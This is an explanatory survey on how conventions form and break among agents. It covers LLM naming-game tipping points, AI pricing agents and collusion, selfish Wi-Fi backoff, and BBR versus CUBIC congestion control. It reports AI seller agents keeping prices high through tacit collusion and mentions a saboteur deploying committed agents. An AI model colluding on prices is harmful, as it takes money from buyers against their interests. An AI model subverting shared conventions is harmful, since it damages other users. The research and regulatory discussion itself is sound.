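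When only the letters Q and M were available, Llama 3 groups settled on M in all 40 runs, even though agents with no experience of the game showed no significant preference for either letter. The bias toward M developed as agents responded to their early successes and failures.

To test how firmly a convention holds, the researchers started each group with every agent using the same letter, then introduced committed agents that always used the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the group. The favoured letter is the one that groups of that model more often settled on by themselves.

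| Model | Group size | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With fewer committed agents, both letters remained in use. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent, so some of these groups were much easier to convert than people and others much harder.

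Based on payoffs alone, the threshold would be one half, because an agent gains by switching only if more than half of its partners use the new letter. Smaller minorities probably succeed because agents judge by only a few recent encounters. In a group of 24 with five committed agents, an ordinary agent will by chance meet committed agents in at least three of its last five encounters about 7 per cent of the time. If it then switches, it also exposes others to the new letter.

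These takeovers happen because ordinary agents adjust to the partners they meet, while committed agents keep using the same letter. Payoff-biased imitation, in which agents copy whoever scores best, can't explain them. A lone committed agent loses 50 points in every encounter with the others, who gain 100 whenever they meet each other, so an agent that copied the most successful ones would keep the old letter. A saboteur might accept the losses to change the convention, and an operator could cause the same change by accident by deploying a batch of agents with an outdated fixed instruction.

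Once the whole group has switched, everyone earns 100 points per encounter again, so agents lose points only during the change. A switch to a worse convention could do lasting harm, but the experiments did not test this. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and each threshold is based on ten runs, or three for Llama 3. Agents earned the same whichever letter they agreed on, so the thresholds may not apply to conventions that benefit some agents more than others.

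### Why restraint is harder to sustain

An aggressor may gain by breaking a rule of restraint even if everyone else complies, as in the API example with a gradual slowdown. A mediator can't fix this by assigning roles, because an assistant told to hold back would still gain by ignoring the instruction. The rule needs something that changes the payoffs, such as punishment by other agents or outside enforcement.

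Where a service can tolerate heavy use up to a threshold, a tie-breaking rule that assigns turns may work better than asking every assistant to hold back. In the example with four assistants, the provider could name two to hold back in each period and rotate the duty. Two restrained and two aggressive assistants were already an equilibrium, so no assistant gains by ignoring the rota. Each assistant alternates between 2 units and 3, averaging 2.5, compared with 2 if all four held back.

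### When breaking a rule helps outsiders

Sellers that keep prices high are refraining from undercutting each other. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models *N* sellers that repeatedly set prices between 0 and 1. The cheapest seller makes the sale and earns its price, and sellers that tie for cheapest share the income. Costs are zero, so competition would push the price close to 0. But AI agents that respond to past prices can keep it at 1, for example if any undercutting would start a lasting price war.

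In the model, one seller then stops using its AI agent, perhaps because it distrusts the software or fears the competition authorities. A person sets the seller's prices instead, using a simple "no-regret" strategy, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the prices the other sellers actually charged.

A retaliatory price cut can remove the gain from undercutting even if the price stays above 0. Suppose ten AI sellers charge 1 but threaten to charge 0.1 permanently if anyone undercuts them. The defector triggers the threat, learns to charge just under 0.1 and makes every sale. It then earns about as much as it did when it charged 1 and made a tenth of the sales.

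More elaborate threats can keep the price higher, but there is a limit. When ten sellers share the market equally at a price of 1, each averages 0.1 per round. Because they were in equilibrium, the defector can't earn noticeably more than 0.1 by switching strategy. If the lowest rival price were above 0.5 in more than a fifth of rounds, the defector could charge 0.5 throughout and earn more than 0.1. A no-regret strategy would eventually average at least about as much as charging 0.5 throughout, so the lowest rival price can't be above 0.5 that often.

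The same reasoning, applied to every price level, shows that the average price with *N* sellers is at most about (1 + ln *N*)/*N*, which is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. If sellers' profits differ, Collina and colleagues prove a limit of the same order for any defector that earned no more than the median. With several defectors, the limit is about *M*/e^(*M* − 1), where *M* is the number of defectors, whoever they are and whatever the other sellers do. It is about 0.41 for three defectors and 0.09 for five.

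With ten equal sellers, one defection therefore reduces the sellers' total income per sale from 1 to 0.33 or less, and buyers save exactly what the sellers lose. Unlike an aggressor in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector does this damage without having to spread. It gains nothing either, so users who copied the most profitable seller would have no reason to copy it.

When only one seller defects, the effect depends on which one it is. If the seller with the highest profit defects, the price may hardly change, because the others may already have been leaving it nearly all the sales. Collusion can also survive if the AI agents know who has defected and how, and can settle on new strategies in response. They then no longer have to keep the defector's earnings low to make its original strategy worthwhile, so the price can stay close to 1 with any number of sellers. In the model, buyers always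 choose the cheapest seller, which makes undercutting unusually effective.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as sellers in a market where a cheaper seller attracts more buyers but not all of them. Most of the sellers used a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. Two sellers instructed to value future profits settled at an average price of $1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price of $1.47. When one of the two valued only current profit, the markup fell by about half, to 10 per cent, with an average price of $1.62.

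A simple model in the same paper explains why both sellers must be patient. Suppose a seller earns 3 in the round when it undercuts its rival, 2 per round while collusion lasts and 1 per round after it breaks down. Collusion is worthwhile only if the seller values profit in the next round at least half as much as profit now. If the rival detects undercutting only half the time, the threshold rises to two thirds. In the experiments, the markup fell to 7 per cent when one seller could not see its rival's past prices.

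Other differences between sellers had less predictable effects. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model kept prices 21 per cent above the competitive level, with the larger leading and the smaller following. An LLM seller and a Q-learning seller never settled on a stable price, and their markup was between 2 and 8 per cent. Adding sellers did not steadily lower prices. Measured against the same competitive price, the markup was 36 per cent with three patient sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

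A competition authority may therefore want to protect sellers that ignore the convention. Collina and colleagues suggest that regulators should check whether less profitable sellers are pricing competitively, instead of looking only at the most profitable ones. Keppo and colleagues suggest limits on data sharing and policies that encourage sellers to use different algorithms.

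## What happens when some senders refuse to back off on a shared channel?

When two nearby devices transmit on the same radio channel at once, their signals usually interfere and neither message gets through. If both waited the same fixed time before retrying, their messages would collide again. Aloha, a wireless network protocol that the University of Hawaii developed in 1971, solved this by making each sender wait a random time after a collision.

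Wi-Fi uses a more elaborate method called CSMA/CA (carrier-sense multiple access with collision avoidance). A device listens first and waits while the channel is busy. It then draws a random number from a range called the contention window, counts down that many short slots, and transmits when it reaches zero. The countdown pauses whenever another device transmits. The device doubles its window after a collision, up to a maximum, and returns to the smallest window after a success. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) simulated Wi-Fi with a window that starts at 31 slots of 9 microseconds and can grow to 1,023 slots.

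Each Wi-Fi device draws its own waiting time before it sends. *CWmin Estimation and Collision Identification in Wi-Fi Systems* (2021) points out that this method shares the channel fairly only if every device complies. A device that always draws short waiting times gets more turns.

### When sending costs nothing

*Near-Optimal Deviation-Proof Medium Access Control Designs in Wireless Networks* (Phan, Park and van der Schaar, 2010) analyses a simplified channel with *n* senders that always have a packet to send. In each time slot, every sender either transmits or waits. A sender gets a payoff of 1 if it transmits alone, and 0 if it waits or transmits at the same time as another sender.

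A sender's average payoff is the probability that it transmits multiplied by the probability that all the others wait. The sender controls only the first probability, so transmitting more often never lowers its payoff, and raises it whenever there is some chance that all the others wait.

When *n* senders all transmit with the same probability, total throughput, the average number of packets that get through per slot, is highest if that probability is 1/*n*. If ten senders each transmit with probability 0.1, total throughput is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.387. About 35 per cent of slots are empty and 26 per cent have collisions. If one sender then starts transmitting in every slot, its own throughput rises tenfold, from 0.0387 to 0.387, and the other nine get nothing through. Total throughput stays the same, so the first aggressor's gain comes entirely from the others. If a second sender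 also transmits in every slot, every packet collides and nothing gets through.

Milder aggression causes damage more gradually. The table shows packets per 1,000 slots when aggressive senders transmit half the time and restrained senders transmit a tenth of the time.

| Aggressive senders out of ten | Each aggressive sender | Each restrained sender | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 38.7 | 387 |
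| 1 | 194 | 21.5 | 387 |
| 2 | 108 | 12.0 | 311 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 3.7 | 155 |
| 10 | 1.0 | – | 9.8 |

In every mixed group, an aggressive sender gets nine times as much as a restrained one, and a restrained sender that became aggressive would get five times as much as before. Aggression therefore takes over, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether senders copy the most successful or calculate their own gain. Once four senders are aggressive, even they each get less than they did when everyone was restrained. Aggressive senders would also go beyond transmitting half the time, since each could still gain by doing so.

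If all senders use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for all of them to transmit all the time, and no packets get through. There are also unequal equilibria, such as one sender always transmitting while the rest stay silent. The silent senders can't gain by transmitting, because they would only cause collisions. In this equilibrium, every slot carries a packet, but nine of the ten senders get nothing through.

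If the ten took turns sending alone, each would average 0.1, more than two and a half times what they get from random waiting. Random waiting is useful because it needs no agreement about whose turn it is.

### When each attempt has a cost

Transmitting drains a battery, which can be enough to stop aggression from taking over. Suppose each attempt lowers the sender's payoff by *c*, a number between 0 and 1, whether or not it succeeds. *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* (Antoniadis, Fdida and colleagues, 2012) compares the two-sender case to the game of Chicken. In two of the game's equilibria, one sender transmits and the other waits. In the third, each transmits with probability 1 − *c*.

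The same reasoning works for *n* senders. Waiting always gives 0. If the others each transmit with probability *p*, transmitting succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), so it gives (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) − *c* on average. A sender is willing to randomise only if the two are equal:

(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *c*

Senders transmit so often that the chance of success falls until it equals the cost of an attempt. With ten senders and a cost of 0.1, each sender's transmission probability *p* is about 0.226. Total throughput is also about 0.226, compared with 0.387 if each sender transmitted with probability 0.1.

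The senders' net gain at this equilibrium is zero. In 1,000 slots they make about 2,257 attempts, which cost them 226 in total, and they get 226 packets through. If each transmitted with probability 0.1, they would make 1,000 attempts and get 387 packets through, for a net gain of 287. A probability of about 0.08 would make the net gain slightly higher.

This equilibrium can also describe a mix of fixed types. If a large population forms random groups of ten, and some agents always transmit while others never do, the population settles at 22.6 per cent transmitters. Above that share, transmitting has a negative average payoff, so staying silent is better. But in a single group of ten that stays together, fixed roles lead to one permanent transmitter and nine silent agents.

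A higher cost can make selfish senders use the channel better, as the table shows for ten senders at the randomised equilibrium.

| Cost per attempt | Probability of transmitting | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| 0.387 | 0.100 | 0.387 |
| 0.6 | 0.055 | 0.331 |

In the Hawk-Dove game, making injuries more harmful could leave the players better off. On the shared channel, senders' net gain stays at zero however much energy or money each attempt takes, because a sender can always get zero by staying silent. The same was true in the waiting contests Maynard Smith analysed. If senders pay a fee instead of using energy, the value goes to whoever collects the fee. A network that charged 0.387 per attempt would get the best throughput from selfish senders but leave them no better off than if they had never used the network.

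Too much restraint can also lower throughput. Antoniadis and colleagues model senders that give weight to other senders' throughput, and more weight when the others transmit less. If the channel is overloaded, a small weight raises everyone's throughput. If senders already transmit less often than 1/*n*, giving weight to others lowers throughput further. A sender may find it hard to tell which situation it is in, because an idle channel can mean either that others are holding back or that they have nothing to send.

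Bulychev, David and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Nash Equilibrium in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks*, simulated a version of Aloha in which nodes start at slightly different times. Each node had to deliver one packet within 50 units of time, and an energy limit let it transmit for at most 3 of them. With five nodes, the equilibrium probability of transmitting was 0.35, while the best probability for all nodes to use was 0.22. The chance of delivering the packet in time was almost the same, at 89 per cent in equilibrium and 90 per cent at the optimum. With eight nodes, the probabilities were 0.41 and 0.14, and the chance of success was only 50 per cent in equilibrium, compared with 76 per cent at the optimum. These equilibria are approximate, but a node could raise its chance of success by at most about 1 per cent of its current value by changing its own probability. The energy limit therefore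 prevented a complete collapse, but it worked less well when the channel was more crowded.

### Aggressive devices on Wi-Fi

On Wi-Fi, an empty slot wastes only a few microseconds, while a collision wastes the time of a whole packet. Yu and colleagues use packets that last as long as 120 slots. Devices that wait long enough to avoid most collisions can therefore use the channel far more efficiently than in the simple game, but they lose more if they stop waiting.

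In *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks* (2005), Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues studied devices that keep a fixed contention window *W* and never double it after a collision. In their model, such a device transmits with probability 2/(*W* + 1) each time it has a chance to, so with a window of 1 it transmits every time. The table shows the results of their throughput formula for ten such devices, using the slot and packet lengths from Yu and colleagues and leaving out headers and acknowledgements.

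| Window used by all ten devices | Share of time spent on successful packets |
|---|---|
| 150 | 89% |
| 31 | 73% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 1 | 0% |

When ten devices share a channel, a backoff window of about 150 is best for the group. If one device cut its window to 31, its share of the time would rise from about 9 per cent to 32 per cent, and the other nine would fall to about 6 per cent each.

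Čagalj and colleagues found the same incentive in simulations of 20 nodes, one of which was aggressive. The smaller that node's window, the more throughput it took from the other 19.

When several devices are aggressive, at least one of them has a window of 1 in every equilibrium of the one-shot game. That device gets all the throughput unless another also has a window of 1, in which case no device gets any. With *C* aggressive devices and windows from 1 to *W*max, there are *W*max^*C* − (*W*max − 1)^*C* equilibria. Two devices with windows of up to 32 have 63 equilibria. One device takes the whole channel in 62 of them, and the network collapses in the other because both devices have a window of 1.

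Čagalj and colleagues nevertheless consider collapse the most likely outcome, because every aggressive device tries to take the channel for itself. Their argument depends on transmitting carrying no penalty, so that a device already shut out loses nothing by also choosing a window of 1. If failed attempts wasted energy it needed, the device would do better to stay silent and leave the channel to its rival.

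The aggressive devices would all be better off if they all backed off somewhat. Their combined throughput was highest with a window of 30 when 10 of the 20 devices were aggressive, and with a window of 20 when seven were. Neither outcome is an equilibrium of the one-shot game, because any one device could gain by using a smaller window, unless the others punish it.

Rule-following nodes gain little when aggressive nodes show restraint. In one run of 1,000 seconds, nine aggressive nodes kept a window of 30, and the tenth started at 10 but moved to 30 after the others jammed its packets. The aggressive nodes averaged about 11,500 bytes per second and the ten rule-following nodes about 2,300. Rule-following nodes start with a window close to 30, so most of this fivefold difference arose because the aggressive nodes refused to double their windows after collisions.

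Čagalj and colleagues speculate that all nodes would eventually become aggressive, since those that follow the rules get so little. This is consistent with payoff-biased imitation, but they fixed in advance which nodes were aggressive in their simulations and did not test whether others would copy them.

### When the best choice is not to wait at all

Bulychev and colleagues also simulated IEEE 802.15.4, a standard for low-power devices such as wireless sensors and smart-home controls. These devices wait for a random time, check that the channel is clear and then transmit. Switching from listening to transmitting takes a moment, so two transmissions can still collide. Each node chose a number from 0 to 50 that scaled all its waiting times, and its goal was again to deliver a packet within limits on time and energy. With five independent nodes, the equilibrium was 0, which means no backoff.

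The energy limit led to some restraint in Aloha but not here. Bulychev and colleagues explain that a selfish node can retransmit immediately after a collision because the honest nodes will probably hear it and hold back, which prevents another collision. This explains why the first aggressor gains. In the simulations, not backing off was still a node's best choice when none of the other nodes backed off either.

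Nodes backed off again when they formed two coalitions, as they might if several devices belonged to the same user. They had a reason to wait because a node that never does gets in the way of its own partners. With five nodes in each coalition, the equilibrium backoff setting was 28 and the chance of success was 83 per cent, compared with 48 and 86 per cent at the optimum. An AI operator with many agents on one service would have a similar reason to restrain them if it judged them by their combined results.

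### Learning agents beside ordinary devices

In several studies from 2025, learning agents control Wi-Fi access points, which connect nearby devices to a network. Yu and colleagues trained four access points by reinforcement learning, then replaced some of them with access points that followed the standard rules. In the table, throughput is the share of time spent on successful transmissions. Total throughput can exceed 1 because some access points can transmit successfully at the same time.

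| Learning access points out of four | Average throughput of an ordinary one | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.874 |
| 2 | 0.227 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.221 | 1.28 |
| 4 | – | 1.43 |

With two learners and two ordinary access points, a learner averaged about 0.30, and the ordinary ones did no worse than before because the learners still used CSMA/CA to compete for turns. Yu and colleagues gave both kinds of access point turns of equal length, and the learners gained by making better use of theirs. When one won a turn, it coordinated with the other learners so that several could transmit at once at suitable power levels.

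Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Access Point Coordination in Agentic AI Wi-Fi with Large Language Models*, used LLM agents in a similar way. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 controlled each access point, and the agents negotiated in ordinary language over who would transmit in which slot. Fan and colleagues report that two of these access points did not disrupt ordinary traffic when they shared a channel with several ordinary access points. Like the ordinary ones, the LLM-controlled access points competed for turns by CSMA/CA.

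Neither experiment shows what an agent would do if it could choose its own contention window. The model of Čagalj and colleagues suggests that an agent rewarded for its own throughput would learn to use a small window. An agent could also be aggressive while following the backoff rule, by holding the channel for longer after winning a turn.

Ordinary access points can harm those that learn to coordinate their transmissions. In *Coordinated Spatial Reuse Scheduling With Machine Learning in IEEE 802.11 MAPC Networks*, Wojnar, Tomaszewski and colleagues (2025) added ordinary access points near four coordinated ones. As they added more, the coordinated transmissions performed worse because there were more collisions and fewer chances to transmit together.

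Learners can also starve one another of access to the channel. Yu and colleagues placed three learning access points so that the middle one suffered the most interference. When the reward was the number of successful transmissions across the network, total throughput reached about 1.8, but the middle access point and its users got very little access to the channel. When the reward also took fairness into account and penalised collisions, the middle access point got almost as much throughput as the others, but the total fell to about 1.5.

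Poor results need not come from selfishness either. Fan and colleagues placed two LLM-controlled access points so close together that usually only one should transmit at a time. Throughput was 1.00 when the access points could negotiate and 0.4 when they couldn't. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to selfish and short-sighted decisions. But two senders that each tossed a coin in every slot to decide whether to transmit would have reached at least 0.5, and two that always transmitted would have collided almost every time. The agents may have been unable to work out whose turn it was.

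## What happened when a less yielding algorithm spread on the internet?

A Wi-Fi device can detect whether its channel is busy, but a computer sending packets of data across the internet cannot directly detect which link on the route is overloaded. If packets reach a router faster than the next link can carry them, they wait in a buffer, and when the buffer is full the router discards new arrivals. Under TCP, the protocol behind many web pages and downloads, the receiver acknowledges the data it gets, so the sender can work out which packets are missing. By convention, the sender treats a missing packet as a sign of overload and slows down. The rules for when to speed up and slow down are called congestion control.

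Early TCP senders had no convention of slowing down when packets were lost. They retransmitted lost packets over links that were already full, so the network stayed busy but delivered very little, a condition called congestion collapse. In October 1986, throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, a few hundred metres apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson reported those figures in a 1988 paper, which proposed that a sender speed up gradually while its packets get through and cut back sharply when one goes missing.

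The remedy relies on the senders, because whoever runs a server chooses the software that sets its sending rate. In their 1999 paper *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, Sally Floyd and Kevin Fall warned that traffic that never slowed down could crowd out traffic that did, and even bring back congestion collapse. A packet that crosses several links before a router discards it wastes capacity on all of them. Floyd and Fall wanted routers to identify and restrict heavy senders that did not yield.

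*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, a 2002 paper by Aditya Akella and colleagues, modelled this concern as a game. Each flow, a stream of packets from one sender to one receiver, adjusted how quickly it sped up and how far it cut back after a loss to maximise its own throughput. With an older version of TCP called Reno, the Nash equilibria were reasonably efficient, because a flow that lost several packets at once often had to stop and wait. A newer version let receivers report exactly which packets were missing, so senders could recover easily. This removed a penalty for aggression, and the equilibria became very inefficient.

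### How CUBIC and BBR compete

On the internet, the aggressive algorithm CUBIC largely replaced the more restrained New Reno, a later version of Reno. This happened partly because CUBIC took bandwidth from New Reno flows, according to Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022), in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*. Operators who cared about throughput had little choice but to switch. But CUBIC still slows down after packet loss, so the convention survived in a weaker form.

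A CUBIC sender limits how much unacknowledged data it has in the network at once, and this limit is called its window. After a loss, CUBIC cuts the window to 70% of its previous size. The window then grows along a cubic curve until the next loss, quickly at first, slowly near its old size, and quickly again beyond it. On its own, CUBIC therefore keeps adding data until the buffer overflows.

Google introduced the BBR algorithm in 2016. BBR estimates the available capacity from the rate at which its data arrives, and the path's delay from the shortest round trip it has measured. It mostly sends at the estimated rate, but in every eighth round trip it sends 25 per cent faster to test for spare capacity, then 25 per cent slower to clear any queue. Every ten seconds or so, it cuts back to four packets in flight for about 200 milliseconds to let the buffer drain and measure the round trip again.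 The first version of BBR largely ignored packet loss.

BBR does have a limit of its own, keeping no more than twice the bandwidth-delay product (BDP) in flight. The BDP is the amount of data needed to keep the path full, and equals the link's capacity multiplied by the round-trip time without queues. For a 100 megabit-per-second (Mbps) link with a 40-millisecond round trip, it is 500 kilobytes. Engineers also measure buffers in BDPs. A full buffer of 2 BDP on this link would delay every packet by another 80 milliseconds.

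BBR's search for spare capacity overflows a small buffer. CUBIC cuts its window after the resulting loss, but BBR doesn't. CUBIC can fill a large buffer, while BBR stops at its limit. CUBIC's packets stay in the buffer when BBR drains its own, which distorts BBR's measurements. BBR then counts part of the delay from CUBIC's queue as the path's own delay, so it overestimates the bandwidth-delay product (BDP) and raises its limit.

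BBR spread quickly. In *The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census*, Mishra, Sun and colleagues (2019) found CUBIC on about 36 per cent of 20,000 popular websites and BBR on 22 per cent. Several heavy users of bandwidth, such as YouTube, used BBR, so BBR's share of traffic was probably above 40 per cent. The researchers predicted that some variant of BBR would replace CUBIC as the most common algorithm.

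### Where the model puts the equilibrium

Three years later, Mishra, Tiu and Leong predicted that BBR would not completely replace CUBIC. In their model, every flow has the same round-trip time and always has data to send, and the shared link is always busy. Each website picks the algorithm that gives it more throughput.

The model takes three steps to work out, with data measured in BDPs. Suppose the buffer holds *B*, and BBR flows together take a share *s* of the link.

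1. A flow's throughput equals its data in flight divided by its actual round-trip time. BBR keeps twice its throughput multiplied by its estimated round-trip time in flight, so the actual round trip must be twice the estimate.
2. With a full buffer, the actual round trip is 1 + *B* times the round trip without queues. BBR's estimate is 1 + *q* times as long, where *q* is the queue that CUBIC leaves behind while BBR measures. Since 1 + *B* = 2(1 + *q*), *q* must be (*B* − 1)/2.
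3. Just before a loss, CUBIC has a share 1 − *s* of all the data in the buffer and on the path. It then cuts this amount to 0.7 times its size. What remains is the queue *q* plus CUBIC's data on the path.

If all the CUBIC flows cut back together, this gives:

*q* + *q*/(*q* + *sB*) = 0.7(1 − *s*)(1 + *B*)

With a buffer of 2 BDP, *q* is 0.5 and *s* comes to about 0.63. The table gives the solution for other buffers.

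| Buffer | Share of the link that BBR flows take together |
|---|---|
| 1 BDP | 100% |
| 2 BDP | 63% |
| 3 BDP | 50% |
| 5 BDP | 41% |
| 10 BDP | 34% |

The equation does not include the number of BBR flows, so a single BBR flow takes as much bandwidth as nine would together. The advantage of using BBR therefore shrinks as others adopt it. The next table shows how ten flows divide a 100 Mbps link with a 2 BDP buffer.

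| BBR flows out of ten | Each BBR flow (Mbps) | Each CUBIC flow (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 62.6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 20.9 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| 7 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 7.0 | 37.4 |
| 10 | 10 | – |

Six BBR flows and four CUBIC flows are in equilibrium because any flow that switched would slow down. A CUBIC flow would fall from 9.4 to 8.9 Mbps, and a BBR flow from 10.4 to 7.5 Mbps. If operators copied whichever algorithm was faster, the number of BBR flows would alternate between six and seven. With many flows, the share of flows that use BBR settles at the BBR flows' combined share of the link, which is about 63 per cent with a 2 BDP buffer and 41 per cent with a 5 BDP buffer. In the four-way classification of payoff curves, this is a stable mix.

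Mishra, Tiu and Leong argue that an equilibrium exists, using a graph of how the average throughput of a BBR flow changes as more flows use BBR. When BBR is rare, the curve lies above the fair share, which is the link's capacity divided by the number of flows. When every flow uses BBR, the average equals the fair share by definition. If the curve stays above the fair share until then, each remaining CUBIC flow would gain throughput by switching, and the equilibrium is all BBR. If the curve crosses the fair share earlier, the crossing is a mixed-population equilibrium.

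For identical flows, a simpler argument shows that some equilibrium must exist. If all flows start with CUBIC and switch to BBR one at a time, as long as the one switching gains, they eventually reach a point where no further flow would gain by switching. No BBR flow would gain by switching back either, because the last one to switch gained by doing so and the others are in the same position. This argument works for any pair of algorithms, so the model's main contribution is to predict where the equilibrium lies.

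The prediction is less precise when CUBIC flows lose packets at different times. If only one of them cuts its window at a time, CUBIC's total barely falls, so BBR measures a longer queue and its limit rises. With 50 flows and a 2 BDP buffer, the equilibrium moves from about 31 BBR flows to about 37. With a 5 BDP buffer, it moves from about 20 to about 30. A real network should fall between this case and the one where all CUBIC flows cut their windows together.

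### What the experiments found

Mishra, Tiu and Leong tested the prediction with 50 real flows on laboratory links of 50 and 100 Mbps. They used round-trip times of 20, 40 and 80 milliseconds and buffers from 0.5 to 50 times the bandwidth-delay product (BDP). For each setting, they tested every split from 0 to 50 BBR flows, with ten two-minute runs per split. They then looked for splits in which no flow would have gained by switching algorithms.

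The observed equilibria lay within the predicted range except when buffers were very large, where BBR often didn't reach its limit and the model no longer applied. Larger buffers led to more CUBIC flows at equilibrium. Link capacity and round-trip time made no difference once buffers were measured in BDPs. Repeated runs often gave slightly different equilibria, because near the balance point a flow gains or loses very little by switching algorithms.

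CUBIC favours flows with short round trips, because they can raise their windows sooner when acknowledgements return sooner, while BBR favours flows with long round trips, because its limit grows with the round-trip time. In an earlier paper, *Conjecture*, Mishra, Zhang and colleagues (2021) put two flows, with round-trip times of 40 and 80 milliseconds, on a 20 Mbps link. At equilibrium, both flows used BBR when the buffer was smaller than 2 BDP, measured for the shorter flow. With larger buffers, up to 10 BDP, the longer flow used BBR and the shorter one used CUBIC.

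The 2021 experiments with 6, 9 and 12 flows each produced exactly one equilibrium per setting, and the flows with the shortest round-trip times again used CUBIC. In 2022 the researchers tested 30 flows, ten each at 10, 30 and 50 milliseconds, and again found at least one equilibrium for every buffer size. The paper describes running all 2³⁰ possible assignments, which would have taken thousands of years at two minutes each. The researchers presumably treated flows with equal round-trip times as interchangeable, which leaves 1,331 assignments to run.

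This mix arises because different flows do better with different algorithms, as in Schelling's example of people who benefit unequally from restraint. A website may have a lasting reason to keep CUBIC if it mostly serves nearby users, or to choose BBR if it serves distant ones.

Mishra, Tiu and Leong also tested other algorithms against CUBIC, with ten flows and a 2 BDP buffer. BBRv2, which Google designed to be less aggressive than the original BBR, got more than its fair share of bandwidth when only a few flows used it. PCC Vivace, which adjusts its rate by learning, did too. Both could therefore start to spread. In a separate test with 50 flows, BBRv2 also reached mixed equilibria with CUBIC, generally with more CUBIC flows than in the original BBR's equilibria. Copa, which responds to delay, got less throughput than CUBIC in every mix, so an operator who wanted throughput would have no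 reason to switch to it while others used CUBIC.

### What the mix costs

In the Hawk-Dove game, aggression lowers everyone's payoff at the stable mix. The spread of BBR, by contrast, does not reduce total throughput, because the model assumes that the link is always full. In a large population at equilibrium, every flow gets the same throughput as it would if all flows used CUBIC.

In the test with ten flows, adding BBR flows hardly changed the queueing delay until all ten used BBR, because one or two CUBIC flows were enough to keep the queue long for everyone. If senders care about delay, the last CUBIC flows are the aggressive ones. In the worked example, nine BBR flows and one CUBIC flow share the same long queue, but the CUBIC flow gets 37.4 Mbps and the others get 7 Mbps each. Everyone might prefer a network with only BBR, but a single sender could more than triple its throughput by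 switching to CUBIC.

Queues are not guaranteed to be short when every flow uses BBR either. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that the first version of BBR tended to fill buffers of up to 7 BDP even with no other algorithm present. In small buffers, where the model predicts that BBR takes over, BBR flows also lost many packets and shared the link unevenly among themselves. Real users can therefore get very different throughput even when a model predicts equal averages.

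BBR yields less than CUBIC in some conditions, but it still responds to the network. It limits how much data it has in flight, and it lowers its estimate of capacity if its packets stop arriving at the expected rate. The mix of the two algorithms therefore doesn't amount to the congestion collapse that Floyd and Fall feared. An algorithm that sent at a fixed high rate regardless of network conditions would match their warning much more closely.

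### Would the balance survive real traffic?

The model and its tests use long transfers that run without interruption. Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers at Google, objected to this in a mailing-list discussion that Dave Taht began in 2022 under the title *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*. On a real link, web pages and other short transfers keep arriving, and each burst can cause losses. CUBIC cuts its window after each loss and may not recover before the next one, even if the link has room for its traffic.

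Cardwell gave the example of a flow whose fair share is 10 gigabits per second on a path with a round trip of 100 milliseconds. After a loss, CUBIC takes about ∛(0.75*W*) seconds to return to a window of *W* packets. This flow needs a window of about 83,000 packets of 1,500 bytes, so it takes about 40 seconds to recover. If new flows cause losses more often than that, it can't use its fair share. For a more typical home connection, with a fair share of 25 Mbps and a round trip of 30 milliseconds, Cardwell put the limit at roughly two seconds between losses.

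In the model, BBR gains only by taking bandwidth from CUBIC, so its advantage shrinks as CUBIC flows become scarce. But if BBR also uses capacity that CUBIC would have left empty, it keeps part of its advantage no matter how common it becomes. More operators would then switch to it, perhaps all of them.

Mishra and his co-authors had acknowledged in their paper that they tested only long flows. Replying to Cardwell in 2023, Mishra agreed that CUBIC handles such losses badly, but blamed both the signal it uses and how it responds. CUBIC reacts the same way whether it loses one packet or many. Mishra said an algorithm could instead use the share of packets lost over a period, along with the delay, to decide how much to slow down. Cardwell agreed, and said that BBRv2 already took the loss rate into account. Neither measured how much this kind of traffic would shift the balance between BBR and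 CUBIC.

Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023) challenged the forecast with experiments in *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance*. They concluded that BBR may come to dominate part of the internet. The model allows for this, because it predicts that all flows will choose BBR when the buffer is as small as 1 BDP. How many busy links have buffers that small is an open question. Because the equilibrium depends on the buffer, BBR could take over on one link while half the flows on another kept CUBIC, so a single figure for BBR's share of the whole internet would mean little.

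### Rates that never settle

The model also assumes that competing flows reach steady rates, but Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025) found in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* that the rates often keep changing. They ran every mix of ten flows on an emulated 100 Mbps link with a 1.5 BDP buffer and compared the results with several models. The model of Mishra, Tiu and Leong was less accurate than one that followed the sending rates over time.

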